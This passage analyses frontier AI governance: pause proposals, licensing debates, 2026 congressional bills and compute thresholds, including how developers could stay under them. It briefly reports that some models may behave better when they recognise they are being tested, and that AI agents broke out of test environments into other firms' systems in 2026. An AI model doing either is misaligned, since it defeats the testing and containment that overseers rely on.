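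UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, urged governments to apply its existing principles on AI ethics, and the institute counted this as a result of the letter. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act replied with their own letter. They found parts of the institute's text alarmist but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention. They also asked for a world summit, and Britain held one in November.

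American officials preferred to negotiate with the companies. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that the rest of the world was not going to pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the same hearing that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI was therefore more or less doing what the letter asked for, for its own reasons, but it had made no commitment that anyone could check.

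Later that month Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The sentence contains no remedy, which helps explain why the heads of companies that had refused to pause could sign it. The Future of Life Institute complained the same day, in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023), that there was "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

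When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. That is generous, since ChatGPT had already started much of that conversation. The letter did make the subject easier to raise in a parliament, but the pause itself never got beyond a proposal.

### From six months to a treaty

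Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In Time on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted countries to shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. When a reporter raised the article at the White House the next day, the press secretary answered that the administration already had a process for managing the risks of AI.

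Yudkowsky's proposal at least addressed enforcement, and others who shared his fear began to draft treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals made from 2023 onwards. Most set a limit on training compute, and the limits differ by a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil start at 10^21 FLOP, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. All three limits would have covered GPT-4, which was already on sale and took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by outside estimates. Tolga Bilge would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a single international laboratory and forbid anything above 2.5 × 10^25.

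The drafters also disagree about the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti expects that governments will need convincing evidence that a model is dangerous before they step in, and suggests, for example, a controlled trial of whether it helps amateurs make a biological weapon. Existing tests cannot certify a model as safe, so Miotti and Wasil's rule would probably stop the most advanced work for a long time. Requiring evidence of danger would let that work continue until someone found such evidence. Scholefield and colleagues propose a compromise in which government institutes audit every model above a threshold and can pause those whose risks they judge unacceptable.

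No government put any of these drafts forward for negotiation. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024, sets out broad principles but does not limit training. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. In November MIRI published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The book led reviewers and interviewers to discuss a halt, but the United States and China, whose signatures would matter most, did not take up the idea.

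### Why PauseAI stayed small

PauseAI tried to build a protest movement around the demand for a pause. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started the group in 2023 on the chat platform Discord, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. By mid-2026 it had a presence in more than 15 countries. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, which PauseAI believes is a record for an AI safety protest.

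PauseAI's leaders blame this mainly on a lack of money. They say the group has spent less than $600,000 since it began, and in mid-2026 it had enough left to last until October. Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood Research alone total about sixty times that spending. PauseAI's leaders think donors who worry about AI see public campaigning as a poor use of funds, or doubt that anyone could build a movement in time. Volunteers therefore did most of the work, and a local group could collapse when one or two of them moved away or got busy. Until a reorganisation at the end of 2025, about twenty people shared the leadership, and a different subset came to each meeting.

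The leaders also describe a vicious circle in which politicians who privately agree with them will not act without pressure from voters, while few of the many voters worried about AI write to politicians about it. A member of the European Parliament told the group in 2026 that she agreed with its position but needed more public support.

PauseAI gave this account while asking for donations, so it had a reason to stress money. Sympathisers have suggested other causes. The group does not operate in the United States or China, where companies build the leading models, although a separate organisation, PauseAI US, works in the United States. Other campaigns with a similar message have attracted far more support, so PauseAI's name or reputation may put people off. PauseAI replies that ControlAI, the best known of these campaigns, has about ten times its budget.

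PauseAI's clearest success concerned testing. In 2025 its British chapter got 60 policymakers to sign an open letter to Hassabis about Google's safety promises. Press coverage of the letter established that Google DeepMind had not given the British government's testing institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI does not claim to have caused the change.

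### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. The ban would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed, over four times as many as signed the pause letter. They range from Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

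The statement set conditions instead of a six-month limit. This avoided the question of what happens when the time runs out, and allowed people with no objection to existing chatbots or their immediate successors to sign. But nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a government enforcing the ban would still need a measurable limit well short of it. The statement does not propose one or specify who would decide whether the scientists agree and the public consents.

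No government had adopted the ban by the end of 2025. In December President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

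## Why did licensing get a hearing in 2023, fade, and come back in 2026?

In May 2023, less than two months after the pause letter, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to make companies like OpenAI get a licence for their most powerful models. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By December 2026 a senator had introduced a bill to require such approval, and two other proposals in Congress would let the government block a model it considers too dangerous.

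Licensing restricts companies less than a pause does, because development continues, but more than testing alone, which lets a company release a model that has failed a test.

### How a licence would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contained the fullest early design for licensing. Its 24 authors included academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Not all of them endorsed every claim.

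The developer would apply to a regulator, which could license the company, as it would a bank, or approve each model separately, as it would a drug. The regulator could require the licence before training, before release, or at both points. Checks before release are more familiar, but Anderljung and colleagues give reasons for starting earlier. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and the developer's staff and paid testers use it for months beforehand. Some developers may also never release their best model and instead use it to invent things.

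To get a training licence, a company might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents, and assessed the risks before starting the run. Whether a company had to apply would usually depend on how much computing power it planned to use.

To get a release licence, the developer would have to answer two questions about the finished model. Does it have dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon? And does it reliably do what its developer and users intend? Outside experts would check the answers. They would measure danger against what people can already do without the model, so repeating instructions from a library book would not count for much. The result would determine the terms of release:

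1. If the model poses no severe risk, the developer releases it without special restrictions.
2. If testers find no severe risk but remain very unsure, the developer releases it and watches it closely, perhaps for 12 months.
3. If only some uses are dangerous, the developer adds safeguards, such as identity checks on customers.
4. If safeguards cannot reliably contain a severe risk, the developer keeps the model secure and unreleased, and considers deleting it.

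An assistant that could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture would belong in the last group.

A model would need further assessment after approval, because users find new abilities in it and connect it to tools that its testers never tried. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a lighter assessment about every three months. If the results got worse, the regulator could tighten the conditions or revoke the licence, and the developer would have to withdraw the model quickly. The developer can do this while the model runs on its own computers, but it cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

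Even the most careful case for licensing, made by Anderljung and colleagues, gave legislators reasons to wait. They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023, which they wrote did not appear dangerous enough to justify the burden. They thought licences would make sense only if evidence of large-scale risk emerged and milder rules looked inadequate, and they left open which agency should decide.

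### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Supporters of licensing usually point to other dangerous industries that need permission to operate. In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design, and even an experimental aircraft needs one before its first test flight. The FAA can also withdraw permission, as it did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people.

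Aircraft engineers, however, know what load a wing must bear and can bend one until it breaks. AI researchers have no equivalent for a language model and cannot calculate how often it will fail. A certified aircraft also changes little after inspection, whereas customers keep giving a model new tools.

Medicine is a better comparison in one respect, because a regulator can use trials to approve a drug without fully understanding why it works. AI regulators would also have to judge a system by its behaviour. But a drug company tests a particular dose for a particular illness, while a general-purpose model may write a school essay in one conversation and attack a bank in the next. Some AI models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, which a drug can't do. Drug approval is also slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says it typically takes seven to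 eight years, whereas companies replace AI models within months.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a two-stage AI licence. American regulators traditionally gave an operator one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, much as an AI regulator might approve a model's training and then its release. But reactors are huge and their fuel is scarce and easy to detect, while a trained model is a file that can easily be copied. The American rules on dangerous pathogens, which Anderljung and colleagues also cite, may therefore be a better guide. Laboratories that hold certain germs must register, submit to inspections and follow security rules, partly because a thief needs only a small sample to grow more.

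Amodei prefers to compare AI with aircraft for now, but writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, which would call for stricter measures. Governments guard such material and do not approve it for general sale, so treating AI systems the same way would go well beyond licensing.

### The hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and said the rules should spare small companies and open-source researchers. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and argued for regulating particular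 uses of AI through existing agencies.

Others besides Altman wanted licences. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told senators that the country needed "a licensing regime", including limits on sharing the most capable models freely. In the same month, Microsoft published a plan that included licences for advanced models.

The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, took up the idea and published a short framework for a law in September 2023. Its first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Companies would need to register if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or used AI in high-risk settings, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, they would have to manage risks, test before release, control their data and report incidents. The oversight body could audit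 them, and people harmed by a model could sue.

The framework therefore covered much more than the catastrophic risks that worried Anderljung and colleagues, and it included models they considered too harmless to license. It was also only an outline, which did not specify the tests a model had to take or the scores it needed. Hawley and Blumenthal never turned it into a licensing bill.

### Capture, open models and missing tests

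Critics suspected that established companies were asking for a licence because they could afford one. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The suspicion was reasonable, because in June 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to make the AI Act less strict while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation.

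A fixed cost is also a bigger burden for a small firm. If a licence requires $5 million of tests and legal work, it adds 0.5% to a training budget of $1 billion, but 50% to one of $10 million.

Advocates of open models, which anyone may download and alter, also objected that a licence might work as a ban, because a regulator that insists on being able to withdraw a model cannot approve an open release. The entrepreneur Jeremy Howard, replying that July to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, argued that such rules would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access to the best models. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that models could be contained, as they had when responding to the pause letter, and added that a single unlicensed developer could undo the control.

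Anderljung and colleagues report evidence for that last point. DeepMind had a stronger model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. In 2023 a Stanford team built an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600 by fine-tuning Meta's leaked LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. But the imitation was not as good as the original, and both cases involve a model catching up with an older one. A licence might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it. The delay is useful if people spend it patching software or preparing vaccines.

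A regulator also needs a standard to apply. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that nobody had a reliable set of tests for dangerous abilities, and that tests of whether people can control a model were even less developed. Without reliable tests, a licensing official would have to refuse every model or trust the developer's word.

It was also unclear whether any agency could keep up. At the May hearing, Blumenthal warned that companies would outmaneuver an agency without enough money and scientists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar criticism of OpenAI's federal blueprint. It concluded that the blueprint's safety check would bind only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's small AI testing office, could keep pace with every frontier release.

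### The reply to the capture objection

Licensing doesn't have to protect big companies from small ones if it applies only to the biggest. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A start-up with a $10 million training budget would fall far below any sensible threshold and pay nothing. A company that can afford to cross the threshold has already spent far more on chips than it will on a licence. Some barrier would remain, because a newcomer would face the full cost of licensing just as it caught up with the leaders. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller applicants and powers to act against companies that abuse a dominant position.

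Many groups that sell no AI models also support binding rules. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), together with Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and others, wrote to the Senate's leaders that the government must set safety standards and that audits must be compulsory and independent. They wanted this because they did not trust the companies. Without a law, the companies write their own rules, which gives the industry more control than a captured regulator would.

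OpenAI's later conduct fits this reply fairly well. If OpenAI had expected a licence to shelter it from competition, it would probably have kept asking for one, but it stopped. A cynic could answer that OpenAI expected some regulation in 2023 and wanted to shape it, but expected none by 2025.

The reply is weaker on the regulator's independence. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and a congressional investigation found that it supervised them badly. An AI regulator would depend on industry expertise at least as much. Anderljung and colleagues recommend rotating staff, taking advice from people outside the industry, and making officials wait before they can take jobs with companies they regulated. These measures would help, but they would also make it harder to hire people who understand the newest models.

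### From licences to a study of licences

Congress passed no licensing law in 2023 or 2024, and the White House relied on voluntary promises from AI companies and an order requiring them to report large training runs. The Trump administration then took office promising to remove barriers to AI. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS contrasts the first period, when OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, with the second, when the federal government opposed even the states' attempts to regulate them.

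Altman called prior approval "disastrous" on 8 May 2025, at a hearing on how to stay ahead of China. The case for prior approval had not weakened since 2023, and models had become more capable. But asking for it no longer brought a political reward, and Chinese competitors had become much stronger, which made any delay look more damaging.

Anthropic also asked for less than licensing. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew the exact form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, hoping that companies' disclosures would help legislators write better laws later. The strategy was coherent, but it also required little extra work from a company that already published such documents.

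Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a narrower bill. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a federal testing programme to gather "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for Congress. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers would have to take part before putting an advanced model on the market. The Department of Energy would run the tests and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system of oversight. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, that recommendation could include licensing or even nationalisation. Licensing, which the same senators had put first on their list two years earlier, was now one of several options for a report.

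### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) writes that Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI, and that the announcement brought a remarkable shift in what they said and did. In early June the president signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review (Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

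Anthropic published its own proposal that month. Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough, and that models above a compute threshold should undergo compulsory testing by a qualified third party for four risks:

1. cyberattacks;
2. biological weapons;
3. loss of control of AI systems;
4. automated research that could speed up the other three.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, a danger that Anderljung and colleagues had raised in 2023.

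This proposal is close to licensing, but instead of waiting for the regulator's approval, a developer may go ahead after testing unless the regulator blocks it. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff, as critics of licensing expect it to be, because licensing would then hold up safe models, while a power to block would let dangerous ones through.

The details of a bill can weaken a blocking power further. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the company's public position. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider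 how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of allowing the model's release.

Evaluators could certify themselves, so developers could choose whichever one gave them the least trouble. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards in their place. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and automated research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

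Hashim attributes the draft partly to Anthropic's experience of being targeted by the administration. A company targeted this way has a fair reason to want a judge to check an official who dislikes it. Anthropic's draft would have left the model on the market during the litigation, but a court could protect a developer just as well by reviewing the order after the model had been stopped.

### The three proposals in Congress

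Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, had moved faster than Congress usually does. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July, seven weeks after a 269-page discussion draft. The licences in the original bill were for inspectors. In the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a Commerce Department official licenses "independent verification organisations", which examine the largest developers. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

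Supporters saw this as an answer to slow regulators. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers could adapt faster than rules written into law. But competition could also make verifiers lenient if developers choose and pay their own. The government's licence is a safeguard only if the government is willing to revoke it.

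Over the summer, AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. By mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for developers, in a draft that would also override state laws. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the Democratic senator Schiff (2026) called for truly independent monitors inside the companies and a law requiring every company to accept them.

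Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In the same week, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy circulated a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. By then Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and the new version did not have Obernolte's name on it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals as they stood on 4 December. The table lists them with the earlier proposals.

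| Proposal | Does a developer need approval before release? | Can the government block a model? | Who tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, 2025 | No, but it must take part in testing | Only if the developer refuses to take part | Department of Energy |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | No | Yes, for unacceptable risk in four areas | A government agency or authorised private organisations |
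| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | No | Only by persuading a federal court | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No | Yes | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards | Yes | Government evaluators inside the companies |

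Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But a statute would prevent a later president from dropping the requirement without Congress.

Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff could use it, which covers the pre-release period that worried Anderljung and colleagues. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest, with no binding federal safety standards.

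None of the three would override stronger state laws, though the original FRONTIER Act would have. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The move towards federal rules began in the spring, when Mythos showed what a model could do and before most of the summer's incidents. The order of events suggests that those incidents then made legislators bolder.

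The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. A regulator needs some of that time to hire staff and write standards. If AI companies keep releasing models at their recent pace, they will have replaced their best ones several times before the regulator is ready.

None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and Hashim and colleagues could name none for the other two. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The sponsors will then have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress under Democratic control, and a Republican president can veto any that pass.

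## How did an amount of computing power become a legal trigger?

Any law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers. If it says "dangerous models", developers and officials will argue over each one, and nobody can settle the argument until the model has been built and tested. Legislators have therefore used the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which a developer can calculate in advance. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations. The White House, and later California, set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

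### Why computing power appeals to regulators

To build a model, developers need data, algorithms and computing power, usually shortened to "compute". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared these as things a government might regulate. The 19 authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They found four advantages in compute:

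1. Governments can detect it. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, which may cost billions of dollars and cover several football fields.
2. Owners can withhold it. Whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA method of encryption.
3. Inspectors can count it. Chips have known speeds, whereas nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent.
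4. Few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing the main type.

Compute also lets a government act before a model is finished. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so copies of a finished model can spread to places no regulator can see. But a regulator can find a data centre without knowing what its chips are doing. The owner would have to report that, which raises privacy concerns. Sastry and colleagues also warn that control over chips could concentrate power, and that some specialised models may be dangerous despite using little compute.

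Governments can use compute in three ways. They can attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of it, which requires no control over chips. They can decide who may buy or rent chips, as the United States does with its export controls on China, though mainly for military and economic reasons. If several countries agreed to halt AI development, they could also use the chips to check that everyone had stopped. The laws on frontier AI passed so far rely on the first approach.

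### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

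Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. These figures are very close to those Meta published in 2024 for the largest version of Llama 3.1.

An inspector could check the result against the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a cluster of 16,000 would need about 65 days for this run. If a developer with that cluster reported only a tenth of the operations, it would have to explain how it used the chips for the other 58 days.

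The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. The model may generate a great deal of text before training adjusts its parameters, so the compute count depends on whether it includes generating that text. A law that uses a compute threshold has to settle such questions.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues popularised the formula in a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", written mostly at OpenAI. They found that language models predict text better, by a predictable amount, as developers increase parameters, data and compute together. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call this finding the bedrock of compute thresholds. If more compute reliably produces a more capable model, and more capable models can do more harm, a regulator can use compute to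 guess at how much harm a model could do, though critics dispute both premises.

### The numbers in the laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government if they trained a model using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations counted too, developers could not avoid reporting by changing the number format. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, a threshold based on speed rather than total computation.

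The order does not explain how these figures were chosen, and they were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. By outside estimates, 10^26 was about five times the training compute of GPT-4. Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above the threshold at the end of 2024. The White House had in effect exempted every existing product and targeted the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any publicly known model had exceeded the threshold.

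The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The Commission explained that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By the end of 2024, about 20 models had exceeded it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

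California's Senate Bill 1047 added a cost threshold to the federal figure, covering models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an earlier draft also covered any model likely to perform as well on standard tests as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, that clause would have automatically extended the law to models trained with fewer operations, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied. The legislature passed the bill without the clause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he doubted that a model's size and cost were the right test.

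A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The law reserves the heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

| Rule | The line | What crossing it triggers | What became of it |
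|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and the results of safety tests | Revoked, January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, work to reduce systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | Duties began in August 2025 |
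| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | A safety protocol, a means of shutting the model down, outside audits and a ban on release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A published report with each new model and reports of critical safety incidents; for large companies, also a published safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |

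Officials set these figures by looking at the models that already existed and deciding whether to include them, not by measuring danger. No experiment has shown that a model becomes hazardous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and a line at 7 × 10^25 would have been just as defensible. Speed limits are also round numbers, but traffic engineers have records of crashes at different speeds.

### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

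Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in 2024. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, released the year before. By the formula above, the smaller model took about a fifth as much training compute. Hooker recommended that governments specify which risks worry them, combine several measures and adjust thresholds as the field changes.

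In the same year Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter, which lets regulators look more closely at the few models above a threshold. They agreed that compute is a crude measure of risk and should not decide by itself which safety measures a developer must take. But they pointed out that a regulator can know how much compute a model will use before training starts, outsiders can check the amount, and small developers can see at once that the rules do not apply to them.

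The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and much depends on what a law requires for the models it covers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a government needs careful evidence before it bans the deployment of a model. But if the law only requires developers to register large models, they consider the burden of a badly placed threshold practically negligible, because it means that some company fills in a form unnecessarily.

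This argument is convincing for models that a threshold catches by mistake, but much less so for models that it misses. A regulator cannot examine a dangerous model it never hears about, however light the paperwork would have been, and officials may take the lack of reports as reassurance. Using the threshold as a first filter has the same weakness, because only models that have crossed it are examined more closely. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly fixes this, but the Commission has to learn about those models some other way.

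### Getting under the line

Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that raise a model's abilities while adding little to its official training compute.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset. The 2023 order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, so a developer could stop just short of 10^26 operations and call the remaining training fine-tuning. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos reviewed, fine-tuning that used 14.4% of the original compute improved performance by about 2%. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. California's 2025 law counts all fine-tuning compute.

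Developers can also use distillation, which means using an existing model to train a new one, for example on the existing model's answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce the compute needed by up to about nine-tenths. With that saving, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations, stay within the American limit, and get a model that would have taken nearly 10^27 operations to train from scratch. Enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it saves between 20% and 76% of the compute.

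The remaining technique moves computation from training to use. A model that "thinks" for longer before answering, or tries a problem many times and picks the best attempt, can match one with much more training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can replace about 99% of the training compute. They want regulators to account for this, but it is hard to see how a training threshold could, because the customer may decide months after release how long the model thinks. One hard question might also use far more computation than a thousand easy ones.

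These savings are rough estimates, because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments designed for other purposes. Developers also have good commercial reasons to use all four techniques, so a model that falls below the compute threshold is not necessarily evidence of evasion.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so for years nobody outside could tell how well the thresholds worked. Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used "considerably less". Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the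 figures include reinforcement learning.

Most American thresholds therefore don't cover most of the year's models from Anthropic, one of the three leading developers. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its new models anyway, but SB 53 requires a report only for models above its threshold. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of these models, although "considerably less" than 10^26 could also mean less than 10^25.

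Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote "most", which allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded that amount. But Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26, and he now thinks that several of them took less than 10^26. Public estimates for other companies' models could be wrong by as much.

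IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, reports that McCandlish said relying on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. Companies seldom ask for rules that would cover more of their own products than their rivals', so the recommendation is more credible. Nobody can check the comparison until the rivals publish their figures too.

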